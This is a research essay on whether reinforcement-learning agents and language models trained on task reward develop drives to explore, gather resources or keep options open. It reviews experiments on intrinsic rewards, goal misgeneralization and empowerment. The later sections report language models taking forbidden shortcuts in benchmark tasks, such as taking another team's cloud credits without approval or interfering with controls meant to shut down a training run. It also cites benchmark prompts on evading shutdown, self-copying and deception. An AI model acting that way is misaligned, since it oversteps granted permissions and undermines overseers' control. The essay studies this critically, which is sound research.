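A learner can achieve higher fitness when it is given a reward other than fitness itself. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that this different reward makes up for the learner's limitations. An agent that could learn and plan perfectly would open boxes or fetch keys whenever this raised its fitness, without a separate reward for doing so.

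They tested this in a small world with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, another appears at the end of a different one. The agent learns a model of this world and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. The search for a reward could combine a reward for eating with a bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. An action last taken two steps ago earns 0.5, and one last taken a hundred steps ago earns 0.99. Unlike a bonus based on visit counts, this one grows again the longer an action goes untried, so the agent never stops exploring.

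With a planning depth of zero, the agent acted at random and no reward could help. At intermediate depths, the bonus helped considerably, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead. At a depth of eight or more, the agent could always plan as far as the worm, so it acted optimally with only the reward for eating and the bonus made no difference.

Other limitations produced larger effects. Singh and colleagues used the same corridors but hid the worm until the agent reached it. The agent planned as though its current position told it everything relevant, so it couldn't take account of which corridors it had just checked. Over 10,000 steps, the results were:

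| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on the bonus | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random actions) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The search scored rewards only by how many worms the agent got, but the best reward put most of its weight on exploring. Sorg and colleagues found that an agent with no intrinsic reward did better if it kept track of the corridors it had checked. It got 0.115 worms per step, compared with 0.075 for the best reward.

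Compensation can also narrow an agent's behaviour by making it averse to part of its world. In another of their experiments, the agent could not tell two positions in a dark room apart, so its model of the room was wrong. The search, which optimised for task success, selected a strong penalty for entering places that the model predicted badly. With this penalty, the agent took the long way round and ate about six times as often as with the fitness-based reward.

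Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, say that searching for a reward should be especially useful in problems with varied environments, changing environments or short lifetimes. In each case, the learner has too little experience of its particular situation.

These comparisons leave out the computing time spent searching for a reward. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010), an agent improves its reward during its own lifetime. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) tests whether this is a good use of computing time by comparing ordinary planning agents with agents that divide their time between planning and improving their reward. In a small corridor world, the agents that divided their time did better with less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the ordinary agents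 did better because they could plan far enough ahead not to need an improved reward. In the board game Othello, improving the reward was worthwhile at the time limits tested.

The benefit extends beyond planners and small worlds. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, trained a reward network alongside the policy on 15 Atari games. The added reward improved performance on all 15, by more than 10% on nine, with settings tuned separately for each game. It also outperformed a constant survival reward on 13 games. The learned rewards varied with the situation, but the analysis does not show what they encouraged.

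### When the world changes after the search

All these searches reject motives that hurt performance too much in the environments they sample, but they can't reject motives whose harm appears only later. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this case directly.

Metoyer's agents had four needs: to see a new view, pick up an object, put one down, and operate a door or open a box. Meeting a need earned intrinsic reward on top of task reward. An evolutionary search set the strength of each need, how far an event relieved it, and how quickly it returned. The search scored each candidate reward by how well agents learned two tasks with keys and doors. The selected reward gave positive weight to all four needs. Agents also learned a third task, which the search had never used, better with this reward than with task reward alone or with a novelty bonus.

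The choice of events mattered a great deal, however. Agents solved the third task in 4 of 20 training runs with the selected reward, compared with all 20 with an earlier hand-designed reward. On this task, agents earned the hand-designed reward for exploring, picking up the key and opening the locked door, but not for handling other objects or doors. All of that reward's needs returned over time.

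Metoyer then trained new agents with the selected reward on one of the original tasks, but added a free action that satisfied every need at once. Average success during training fell from 0.83 to 0.14, which was worse than with task reward alone. The free action had made the selected reward harmful, since agents that had only lost its guidance would have done about as well as those trained on task reward alone.

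This has the structure of a drive, though it has nothing to do with keeping options open. The search selected the needs because they helped with the task, and they continued to shape behaviour when satisfying them interfered with the task. The inner learner could not correct this because its reward was fixed for its lifetime.

### One level of learning or two

Ordinary training has no outer search over rewards, so several of the conditions behind these results are missing or different:

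| | Search over rewards | Training one policy | Training a policy that learns within its context |
|---|---|---|---|
| What selection changes | the reward function | the policy's weights | the policy's weights |
| What carries over to a new task | only the reward | everything the policy has learned | everything the policy has learned |
| What adapts during a task | a new learner | nothing, if the weights are fixed | the policy's memory |

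The middle row matters most. In the boxes experiment, the learner forgot everything at the end of each lifetime, so only the reward could carry over the information that boxes are worth opening. A policy trained directly on all six placements could retain the whole routine of checking the corners, opening a closed box and eating at once. It wouldn't need half-open boxes to be rewarding. Gradient descent may still leave it with a general tendency, as it did with the shared parameter at the fork, but these experiments don't show that it would. The network would also have to form its own features, such as thirst or the time since its last visit, because nobody supplies them.

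A policy that learns within its context has something like an inner learner. RL², one of the methods that Zheng and colleagues compared with their own in 2020, gives the policy a recurrent memory that lasts a whole lifetime. Gradient descent trains the weights to raise the lifetime return, and the agent can then adapt during a new lifetime through its memory, without changing the weights. Two levels of learning can therefore arise from task reward alone. Zheng and colleagues note that their method is a special case of RL² in which the policy and the reward are separate parts.

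Those two levels need not include anything like an intrinsic reward. In Random ABC, a policy with memory could follow a fixed routine of trying A, then C, then repeating the better one. An agent that valued information would do the same, but the two can behave differently when the controls change. When Zheng and colleagues swapped left with right and up with down, the RL² policy did poorly. New agents trained on the learned reward coped with the swap and with extra diagonal moves, and the reward also worked with a different learning algorithm. This suggests that RL² had mostly stored how to act, while the separate reward had stored what to aim for.

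The test is not quite fair to RL², because the controls had never changed during its training. If they had differed in every lifetime, a fixed routine would have failed, and the policy would have had to remember what was worth reaching while it worked out how to get there. An inner loop like the one in the boxes experiment is most likely to emerge when the aims stay the same across tasks but the means of achieving them change. A language model working on unfamiliar problems over a long context may be in a similar position, but none of these experiments used one.

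The argument from limited learners also applies to the inner loop. If the inner loop adapts slowly or plans only a few steps ahead, training could benefit from building in a general preference for exploring or holding resources. Such a preference adds little if the inner loop can learn when exploring or holding resources is useful, just as the bonus added nothing for the agent that could plan eight steps ahead. More capable agents might therefore be better at keeping their options open but have less need of a habit or drive to do so.

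## What appears when only the task is rewarded?

The learners in those searches still had an intrinsic reward, although it was selected for task success. Testing the inference directly requires an agent that never had one. Few experiments look for anything like option-keeping in such agents, and most of the relevant ones were run for other purposes.

### Exploring because it pays

A policy with memory, such as RL², can learn to explore without an exploration bonus. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) proposes that this requires three conditions. Tasks must repeat so that what the agent finds out stays useful, the agent must remember earlier episodes, and training must credit an action for the rewards it leads to in later episodes.

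A small example shows why each condition could matter. Suppose an agent plays one of two slot machines in each of two episodes. One machine pays 1 with a known probability of 52%. The other also pays 1, but its probability could be anything from 0 to 100%, all equally likely. Playing the known machine twice earns 1.04 on average. If the agent tries the unknown machine first, it expects to earn 0.5 in that episode. Half the time the machine pays, which raises the estimate of its probability to 2/3, so the agent plays it again. Otherwise the agent switches to the known machine. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.52 ≈ 1.09. On average, exploring earns 0.02 less in the first episode and about 0.07 more in the second, but only if the machines stay the same and the agent remembers the first result. Training that counted only the current episode would favour the known machine.

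In the main experiment, the agent chose among three such machines, a problem called a three-armed bandit. After each episode, the payout probabilities changed with probability 1/n, so each task lasted n episodes on average. A second experiment used a small grid with holes, where the agent earned more the sooner it reached the goal, and the map changed in the same way. The agent was a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B. Rentschler and Roberts trained it to read a record of recent actions, observations and rewards and to estimate the return from each possible action. They scaled the scores so that 0 matches random choice and 1 matches an oracle:

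| Set-up | Bandit | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| 30 episodes per task, 1,024 tokens of memory, credit across episodes | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 episodes per task | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 episodes per task | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 episode per task | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| 256 tokens of memory | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 64 tokens of memory | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 tokens of memory | −0.052 | not tested |
| No credit across episodes | little change | 0.408 |

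With the full set-up, the agent beat Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, which scored 0.614 on the bandit.

The lowest bandit scores are only weak evidence that the agent stopped exploring. The scores measure how well it uses information, and in these conditions they would fall to about zero even if it kept exploring. If the machines change after every episode, nothing the agent has learned helps, so no method can beat random choice on average. Thompson sampling scored −0.066 under the same condition. An agent with 32 tokens of memory has a similar problem, because it soon forgets what it found.

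The agents' choices are more direct evidence of exploration. In the bandit task, their choices varied at first and became more consistent with experience. In the first three episodes on one gridworld map, agents moved around near the start and never reached the goal. In later episodes, they spent more of their time on a route to it. Some agents found the goal early by luck and then stopped exploring, while others spent whole episodes walking into walls.

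The bandit agent explored even when training gave it no credit for later episodes, which Rentschler and Roberts did not expect. They compare its behavior to Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a random plausible value for each machine and plays the one with the highest draw. A machine with an uncertain value sometimes gets a high draw, so the agent tries it. They suggest that the language model's estimates vary with the details of a long record in a way that resembles these draws. They have no theory to support this, but if they are right, some of the exploration is a by-product of erratic estimates and doesn't depend on information being useful later. In the gridworld, credit across episodes did make a difference.

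Another limitation is that the agents learned from records of random actions, so they never had to find rewards themselves. The experiment shows that task reward can teach an agent to explore when the experience comes from another source. It doesn't address the argument from need, which is about agents that fail to discover rewards in the first place.

Seeking information also differs from keeping options open. In a bandit, all the machines remain available whatever the agent does, so the agent has no options to protect. At the fork, the two aims conflict because an agent seeking information eventually has to try L.

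### Keys with nothing left to open

An experiment with keys and chests is closer to a test of resource gathering. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent in mazes where it picked up any key it touched and used up one key for each chest it opened. Only opening chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could be used to open a chest. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

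In the test mazes, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues saw consistent behaviour across several training runs. They suggest that the agent learned to collect keys because keys were easier to find than chests and were correlated with reward throughout training. Similarly, the shared parameter at the fork moved to the right because most targets were there.

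Task reward alone taught the agent to collect keys, and it kept collecting them after extra keys stopped being useful. This isn't quite option-keeping, though. An agent with three keys and three chests left can already open every chest in any order, so a fourth key adds nothing to the outcomes it can reach. If the agent were tracking its options, it would stop at three, but it kept collecting something that used to provide options.

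Whether this is a habit or a drive depends on how much reward the agent gives up for it. Collecting surplus keys did not reduce the number of chests the agent could open, but the detours delayed opening them. With the training discount factor of 0.999, a 40-step delay lowers the value of a chest by about 4%. The agent had also never encountered a maze with surplus keys, so it had no chance to learn that collecting them wastes time. To count as a drive, the collecting would have to continue after the agent learned this. The experiment is therefore evidence of a habit of collecting keys, but it leaves open whether the agent had a drive.

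A corner of the screen displayed the keys the agent was carrying. Occasionally the agent did much worse because it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach these keys, leaving chests unopened. It seems more likely that the agent failed to recognise what the display meant than that it valued keys more than chests.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows the risk of inferring too much from behaviour. It used the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level. The learning algorithm has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates returns. When the end wall was made passable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases, although the critic gave the highest value to a position just in front of it. An actor can therefore have a tendency that the critic's values don't support. Langosco and colleagues did not compare the two parts in the maze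 with keys, so the critic there might have put no value on the surplus keys.

### How much correction does the habit need?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the experiment in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* and trained some agents on mazes with surplus keys. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. The share of training mazes that resembled the test mazes ranged from 0% to 100%.

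Agents did badly on the test until about 10% of their training mazes had surplus keys. To check the cause, Abdel Sadek and colleagues recorded how many keys agents carried, since carrying more than three is pointless when there are only three chests. This number followed the same pattern as the poor scores. Agents that trained only on mazes with surplus keys did well, so the behaviour came from the mix of training mazes, not from the network or the test.

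The 10% figure is surprisingly high. Each agent trained for 400 million steps at 128 steps per maze, or about 3 million mazes. Even when only 1% of the mazes had surplus keys, the agent saw about 31,000 such mazes and still over-collected keys afterwards.

A theorem in the same work explains how this can happen. If returns range from 0 to 1 and a fraction α of training mazes have surplus keys, an agent that acts badly only in those mazes loses at most α on average. Training that stops at a policy within ε of the best average return can therefore stop at this agent's policy whenever α is no larger than ε. The actual loss may be much smaller than α. For example, if over-collecting lowers the return by 4% in 1% of mazes, the average loss is only 0.0004, which puts little pressure on the agent to stop over-collecting.

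These agents come closer to meeting the definition of a drive than the original ones, because they kept collecting useless keys even after experiencing the loss of reward. But a network can train on 31,000 examples without learning to tell the two kinds of maze apart, and the behaviour mostly went away when the examples became more common. I would call it a habit that training corrects slowly. Neither team varied the length of the detour, so we don't know how much reward the agents would have given up for a useless key.

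Choosing the training mazes differently can speed up the correction. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that favour mazes with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. When they calculated that best return exactly, their most flexible method prevented over-collecting at every non-zero share of surplus-key mazes they tested. When they estimated it from the highest score so far, the method did worse than choosing mazes at random, because agents rarely reached a high score in these mazes by chance. How long a habit lasts therefore depends on how often training includes situations where the habit lowers the return, as well as on how much it lowers it.

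The habit in CoinRun was easier to remove. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was.

### Preferences for things that used to help

The key-collecting agents leave open the more general possibility that agents come to value whatever many tasks have in common for its own sake. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers some evidence for this. Agents learned to seek one goal and then another. The experimenters then had them choose between objects outside their training, and rated the objects with the Elo system used for chess players. The ratings correctly predicted which object agents favoured in about 90% of the pairs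 not used to calculate them. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences among goals they had never had to compare in training.

A feature shared by the goals of both stages also gained more value than one that appeared only in the second stage. The inference depends on learning having this effect. But the features were properties of objects, which the agents could observe directly, unlike the number of options a state offers.

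A language model can also be drawn to keys it doesn't need. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. In a maze with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67% of runs.

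In the maze with two paths, neither path is better, as in the middle column of the fork table, so a habit would show up there first. Two-thirds is more than the half we would expect from a model with no preference, although a bias toward one side of the maze could explain some of the difference. The lower rate in the other maze also fits a habit, but the layouts differ, so we can't treat the gap as a measure of the disadvantage of getting the key. More importantly, the model was trained on human text in which keys are worth having, and the prompt explained what keys do, so its preference for them may not come from task reward at all.

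### A language model trained on checkable answers

RLVR is the kind of language-model training closest to pure task reward, though it comes after several other stages. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed OLMo-3-7B-Think through RLVR in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*. They chose this model because its developers released copies saved at many points during training. It learned first from example answers, then from preferences between pairs of answers, and finally from RLVR.

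Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 of these copies the same 76 prompts from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that covers behaviours such as evading shutdown, making copies of oneself, hacking and deception. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each answer between 0 and 1 for instrumental reasoning. They counted any score of at least 0.5:

| Point in training | Answers with instrumental reasoning | 95% interval |
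|---|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference tuning | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| RLVR step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| End of RLVR | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The early rise is little evidence about the effect of RLVR. The number of prompts rose from 19 to 29 during preference tuning, before RLVR began, and reached 35 at step 200. Between the start of RLVR and step 200 it ranged from 26 to 31, and at the next copy after step 200 it was back to 29. The peak may be chance variation around a level that preference tuning had already set.

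The fall is better supported. Between the first copy and the last, 13 prompts stopped producing instrumental reasoning and 3 started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. The paper gives different p-values for the formal tests in its abstract (0.015 and 0.03) and its body (0.009 and 0.02), but all four support a fall. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%, with p-values of about 0.03.

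A bigger problem is that the trend rests on GPT-4o's scores alone. Alparslan and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, score the same answers, and report that the two judges agreed 68.8% of the time on average. They agreed on 55.3% of answers at step 200 and 88.2% at the end. But a judge that never found any instrumental reasoning would have agreed with GPT-4o about as often, with 68.3% on average, 53.9% at step 200 and the same 88.2% at the end. For the first and last copies, the average gap between the two judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's own average score, which is what we would see if Gemini had given almost every answer a zero. The agreement figures therefore don't confirm the trend.

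The length limit could also have affected the result. Alparslan and colleagues cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, and OLMo-3-7B-Think reasons at length before it answers. If RLVR made the reasoning longer, later copies may have reached the limit more often before proposing anything a judge would count.

Some of the prompts come close to asking for the behaviour. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt, and the prompt invites it to include steps that people might not notice immediately. Answers to such prompts show what the model will write when a scenario points towards scheming, but not whether it would gather resources while working on an ordinary task.

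Even a perfect measurement would test the inference only weakly, because RLVR on short problems offers few situations where premise 2 could apply. Each mathematics problem starts afresh and ends with an answer. The model can't save computing power for the next problem, and staying in operation after it answers doesn't make the answer more correct. Alparslan and colleagues make the same point about the limited incentive such rewards provide. At the fork, the equivalent would be training an agent that always starts one step from its target and never has to choose whether to keep its options open. If training never makes options useful, both sides of the argument would predict that the model won't try to preserve them afterwards.

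The inference fits longer agent tasks better. A model that works for hours on a software project may have a budget, access rights and a machine that could shut down, and all of these can affect whether it succeeds.

### When the shortcut is useful and when it isn't

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested finished models on tasks of this kind, scaled down to short sessions at a computer terminal. Each of their seven tasks had an official way to finish and a shortcut. In one, a team's cloud budget was running out, and the model could take credits from another team without approval. In another, it could interfere with the controls that were about to shut down a training run. A program then checked the system's state to see whether the model had used the shortcut.

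They ran ten models three times on each task under eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models used a shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The rates and differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report imply the following counts:

| Condition | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
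| Critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Vague rules about the shortcut | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The comparison between the two permitted conditions bears most directly on the inference, because they differ only in whether the shortcut is useful. Models used it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't, which is the pattern of instrumental behaviour. If they had a habit of taking spare credits or keeping machines running, it should have appeared more than once when the rules allowed it and nothing depended on it.

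Blocking the official route had the largest effect, since the shortcut was then the only way to finish. In more than four-fifths of those runs, the models still avoided the shortcut, usually leaving the task unfinished. Telling them that the stakes were critical made no difference.

Gemini 3 Flash used a shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, together accounting for two-thirds of all cases. None of the other eight models exceeded 6.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never used one. All ten read the same instructions and had the same tools, so much of the difference between them must come from how their developers built and trained them. The inference from ordinary tasks predicts such a difference only if the training tasks or other parts of the training differed.

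Three of the seven tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases, and the shortcuts in them varied in kind. Taking another team's credits is gathering resources, but overriding a maintenance control to finish a software release is closer to ordinary rule-breaking. The program also made a few mistakes. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had other language models review the 86 cases, and the review supported 83 of them as shortcuts taken for the sake of the task. In 74 of those, the model had tried the official route before taking the shortcut.

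These results come from finished products, which were also trained on human text, on human feedback and to follow rules. That training could have suppressed a habit that task reward had created, so one case in 210 doesn't tell us what task reward would do by itself. The benchmark also has no condition in which the shortcut gets in the way of the task, and only such a condition could reveal a drive.

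A smaller follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, again with the official route blocked. The models used a shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When the experimenters gave them an approved way to report that they were stuck, and counted the report as finishing the task, the number fell to 4, and 14 runs ended with a report. This fits the view that the models pursued credits and running machines only as a way to finish. But a reminder to report problems instead of breaking the rules also reduced the number to 4, though it offered no other way to complete the task.

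## What does high empowerment in a task-trained agent show?

The experiments with keys and shortcuts worked because the experimenters knew in advance which object or action was useless. That knowledge isn't needed to measure empowerment, because a program can estimate empowerment from a record of what an agent did. High empowerment in agents trained on task reward might look like direct support for the inference. Three studies have estimated it in such agents, though none set out to test for a drive.

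### Scoring agents after the fact

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) wanted to compare intrinsic rewards without training a new agent on each one. They recorded the whole training history of seven agents on three Atari games and five agents in Minecraft, 26 agent-environment pairs in total. Some agents learned from task reward, some from a coverage bonus and some from both. One pressed buttons at random and one did nothing.

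They shrank each screen to 8 × 8 pixels in four shades to make counting possible, then counted which actions followed each screen and which screen came next. They used these counts to calculate effective empowerment over a single step. This measures how clearly the agent's actual choices showed up on the next screen, not how many options it had.

Over the 26 pairs, empowerment had a correlation of 0.41 with task reward. The figure was 0.49 for information gain, which is how much the agent's experience could teach it about the environment's rules, and 0.54 for input entropy, which is how varied its screens were. The empowerment scores, in natural units, were:

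| What the agent learned from | Breakout | Seaquest | Montezuma's Revenge | Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Task reward and random network bonus | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Task reward and prediction-error bonus | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.19 | not tested |
| Random network bonus only | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Prediction-error bonus only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.26 | not tested |
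| Nothing (random actions) | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Nothing (no actions) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Matusch and colleagues were surprised that the agent trained on task reward alone had high empowerment in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it earned little reward. But its empowerment was barely higher than the random agent's, and the two earned the same reward to four decimal places. The trained agent had learned almost nothing about the game, so its empowerment is that of a nearly untrained policy.

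The idle agent also raises the correlations between empowerment and reward, because it scores zero on both in every game. Without it, the published values give a correlation of −0.32 instead of 0.48 in Breakout, and −0.33 instead of 0.00 in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In Seaquest, the correlation only falls from 0.61 to 0.53. Six agents per game are too few for reliable estimates, but these results don't suggest that learning a task is generally associated with higher empowerment. In Breakout, the random agent had the highest empowerment, since nearly every action moves the paddle.

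Pooling the whole training history can also inflate the score. Suppose an agent always took the door to R1 in the first half of training and always took the door to R3 in the second. It would score 1 bit in the hall, although its choice never varied within either half.

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring options. It compared children, adults and trained agents in a simplified version of Crafter. For each situation a player had met, the researchers used that player's own experience to calculate the most influence its next action could have, then added up the results. Agents trained on task reward scored about as high as agents trained on a novelty bonus, and higher than agents rewarded for visiting varied states.

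Here, task reward produced as much empowerment as an engineered reward. But total empowerment grows whenever the player discovers another situation in which its actions have an effect, and it rose throughout learning in every group. It reflects what the player has learned to do more than where it prefers to be. The player also received task reward for unlocking achievements and regaining health, so gathering materials and staying alive were the task itself.

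### An estimator for language models

Counting fails for agents that read and write text, because the same situation can appear in many different words. Song and colleagues get round this with an estimator that works as follows:

1. The program takes an observation, the action the model chose, and another observation from a random number of steps later.
2. A small language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and learns to give similar numbers to different descriptions of the same situation.
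3. One network learns to pick the true later observation out of a batch of unrelated ones, using only the current observation. Another does the same using the action as well.
4. The estimate is the average difference between the two networks' scores for the true later observation.

This is effective empowerment again, but over many steps. In the hall, an accurate estimate would be 2 bits for an agent that picks doors at random and 0 bits for one that always goes to R3.

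Song and colleagues checked the estimator in two text games, a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the true values. Rank correlations between estimated and true values were 0.80 to 0.94. The estimator also worked well when they reworded the grid's descriptions. Rewording the puzzle gave mixed results, and in one comparison the average estimate fell to 0.025 bits when the true average was 0.295. This is a concern for web pages, where nobody knows the true value.

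They then applied it to two benchmarks. In WebArena, four language models carried out tasks on four simulated websites, which gives 16 points. In τ-bench, three sizes of one model handled customer service for an airline and a retailer, which gives six. The table compares the rank correlation between empowerment and reward with those of simpler measures of variety and coverage:

| Measure | WebArena | τ-bench |
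|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Variety of states visited | 0.16 | −0.71 |
| Variety of actions | 0.09 | −0.54 |
| Share of states covered | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Length of the run | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Share of states that were unique | −0.38 | 0.60 |

Empowerment had the strongest correlation with reward on both benchmarks, but the evidence is weak. If empowerment and reward were unrelated and the points independent, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would appear about 14% of the time on each benchmark. The τ-bench correlation also pools two sets of tasks with opposite patterns. In the airline tasks, larger models had more empowerment and more reward. In the retail tasks, where every model failed more than 90% of the time, smaller models had more empowerment because they made up invalid tool calls and received a variety of error messages. Much of the pooled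 correlation of 0.71 probably comes from the difference between the two sets of tasks.

Song and colleagues report much higher correlations within three of the four websites, from 0.83 to 0.94, though each is based on only four models. They found no clear relationship on the fourth, a shopping site. They suggest that the models could navigate the site well enough, but that reasoning about prices limited their performance.

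### Why the correlation doesn't reveal a drive

Song and colleagues propose empowerment as a proxy for general capability, partly because of the uniform-reward bound. A correlation between empowerment and task success would support that use, but it is a confound for anyone looking for a drive, because competence can raise both without the agent caring about having options.

In the paper's experiments, removing the instruction to reason step by step reduced the same model's empowerment in the grid from 0.19 bits to 0.01. This was probably because the model got worse at moving around the grid, not because it lost a desire for options. Giving a model more memory of its previous steps raised its empowerment, and across changes like these, reward tended to move in the same direction as empowerment.

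The mechanism appears in a version of the hall where the target is equally likely to be any of R1 to R4 and an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is. A clumsy agent that hits the wall nine times out of ten and otherwise finds the right door has an effective empowerment of 0.67 bits, while a skilled agent that always finds the right door has 2 bits. The skilled agent also earns more reward, although each agent's only goal is to reach its target.

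A low empowerment score can also be misleading, because an agent with a drive for options might not know how to get them. Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the absence of a goal.

One way to deal with this is to measure ability separately. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did so for a different question, which was how fully models use their abilities when given a goal. Their measure is

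GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

where R is the agent's average return, R₀ is the return from random actions, and R_c is the return the agent would get by making full use of its abilities. They estimated R_c by testing each ability on its own. For example, before asking a model to build the tallest possible tower, they tested how accurately it could measure a single block. If random actions earn 10, full use of its abilities would earn 20 and the model earns 15, GD is 0.5.

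The same idea could apply to option-keeping. An experimenter would predict how often an equally able agent with no interest beyond the task would enter the hall, and count only entries above that prediction as possible evidence of a habit or drive. The prediction's accuracy would depend on how well the experimenter had identified and measured the relevant abilities, and long tasks draw on many that are hard to test separately.

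The environment can also force empowerment and success to rise together. In one WebArena experiment, Song and colleagues required the model to find a username and password and log in before it could start its task. GPT-4o with a short memory did so in 137 of 182 runs. The average empowerment estimate was 0.27 bits for entering valid login details and −0.09 for entering invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error.) The result suggests the estimator can flag moments when an agent gains access. But every task lay behind the login page, so a model with no drive to gain access would also have logged in. Song and colleagues note that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power.

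Even with competence and environment held equal, effective empowerment would be the wrong quantity, because it measures a policy's influence, not its preference among states. An agent with a strong drive might go right in every episode, whatever the reward in L, and then always enter R3. Its effective empowerment would be 0 bits both at the fork and in the hall. A second agent that goes straight to whichever of the five rooms is its target has no preference for the hall, but its one-step effective empowerment is 0.72 bits at the fork and 2 bits in the hall, so the measure wrongly ranks it above the first agent.

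The second agent's score comes from the variety of its tasks. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals so that the recordings would contain varied behaviour. This is reasonable for measuring capability, but changing the mix of goals can change an agent's score even if the agent stays the same.

Under the definitions Ji and colleagues use, effective empowerment can't exceed potential empowerment, so an agent with 2 bits of effective empowerment must be in a state with at least 2 bits of potential empowerment. It doesn't follow that the agent went to that state because of its potential empowerment.

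### Following one agent through training

An estimate of empowerment would be more useful if experimenters tracked it through a single training run with the tasks and environment fixed, because differences between environments could then not explain the result. Alparslan and colleagues did something similar with a judge's scores when they gave the same prompts to different training checkpoints of one model.

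The quantity to track is the potential empowerment of the states the agent enters. The earlier training example at the fork, in which a shared parameter moves to the right before the agent learns when to go left, implies the following figures:

| Updates | Average return | Empowerment of the first state entered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 bits |
| 150 | 0.77 | 1.68 bits |
| 400 | 0.85 | 1.68 bits |
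| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.60 bits |
| Best policy | 1.00 | 1.60 bits |

Most of the rise from 1.00 to 1.68 bits comes from the agent learning its tasks, since an agent that always went to its target would enter the hall in 80% of episodes and average 1.60 bits. Only the extra 0.08 bits suggests a tendency to go right when the task doesn't call for it. By 1,000 updates this excess is gone, but the agent would still go right 87% of the time if given an unfamiliar task description. Measuring empowerment only on the training tasks would therefore miss this habit. On unfamiliar tasks with equal rewards on both sides, the agent would average 1.74 bits, compared with 1 bit for an agent with no preference.

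Empowerment that rises in step with return is weak evidence of a drive, because the task may simply require it. In *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, simulated agents evolved over thousands of generations to solve one navigation task. Several measures of how they processed and integrated information rose along with fitness, which suggests that the task required those abilities. Stronger evidence of a drive would be empowerment that kept rising after return had levelled off, or that stayed above the level the best policy needs.

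Experimenters would have to measure empowerment the same way throughout. An estimate based on the agent's own skills rises as the agent learns more skills, even if it keeps visiting the same states. Experimenters could avoid this by scoring every copy of the agent with one fixed set of skills or an exact model of the environment. They would also need to check the estimate itself, because trivial movements can produce a high one. For this reason, Ji and colleagues recorded simple physical quantities in their robot experiments, such as the robot's distance from the ball.

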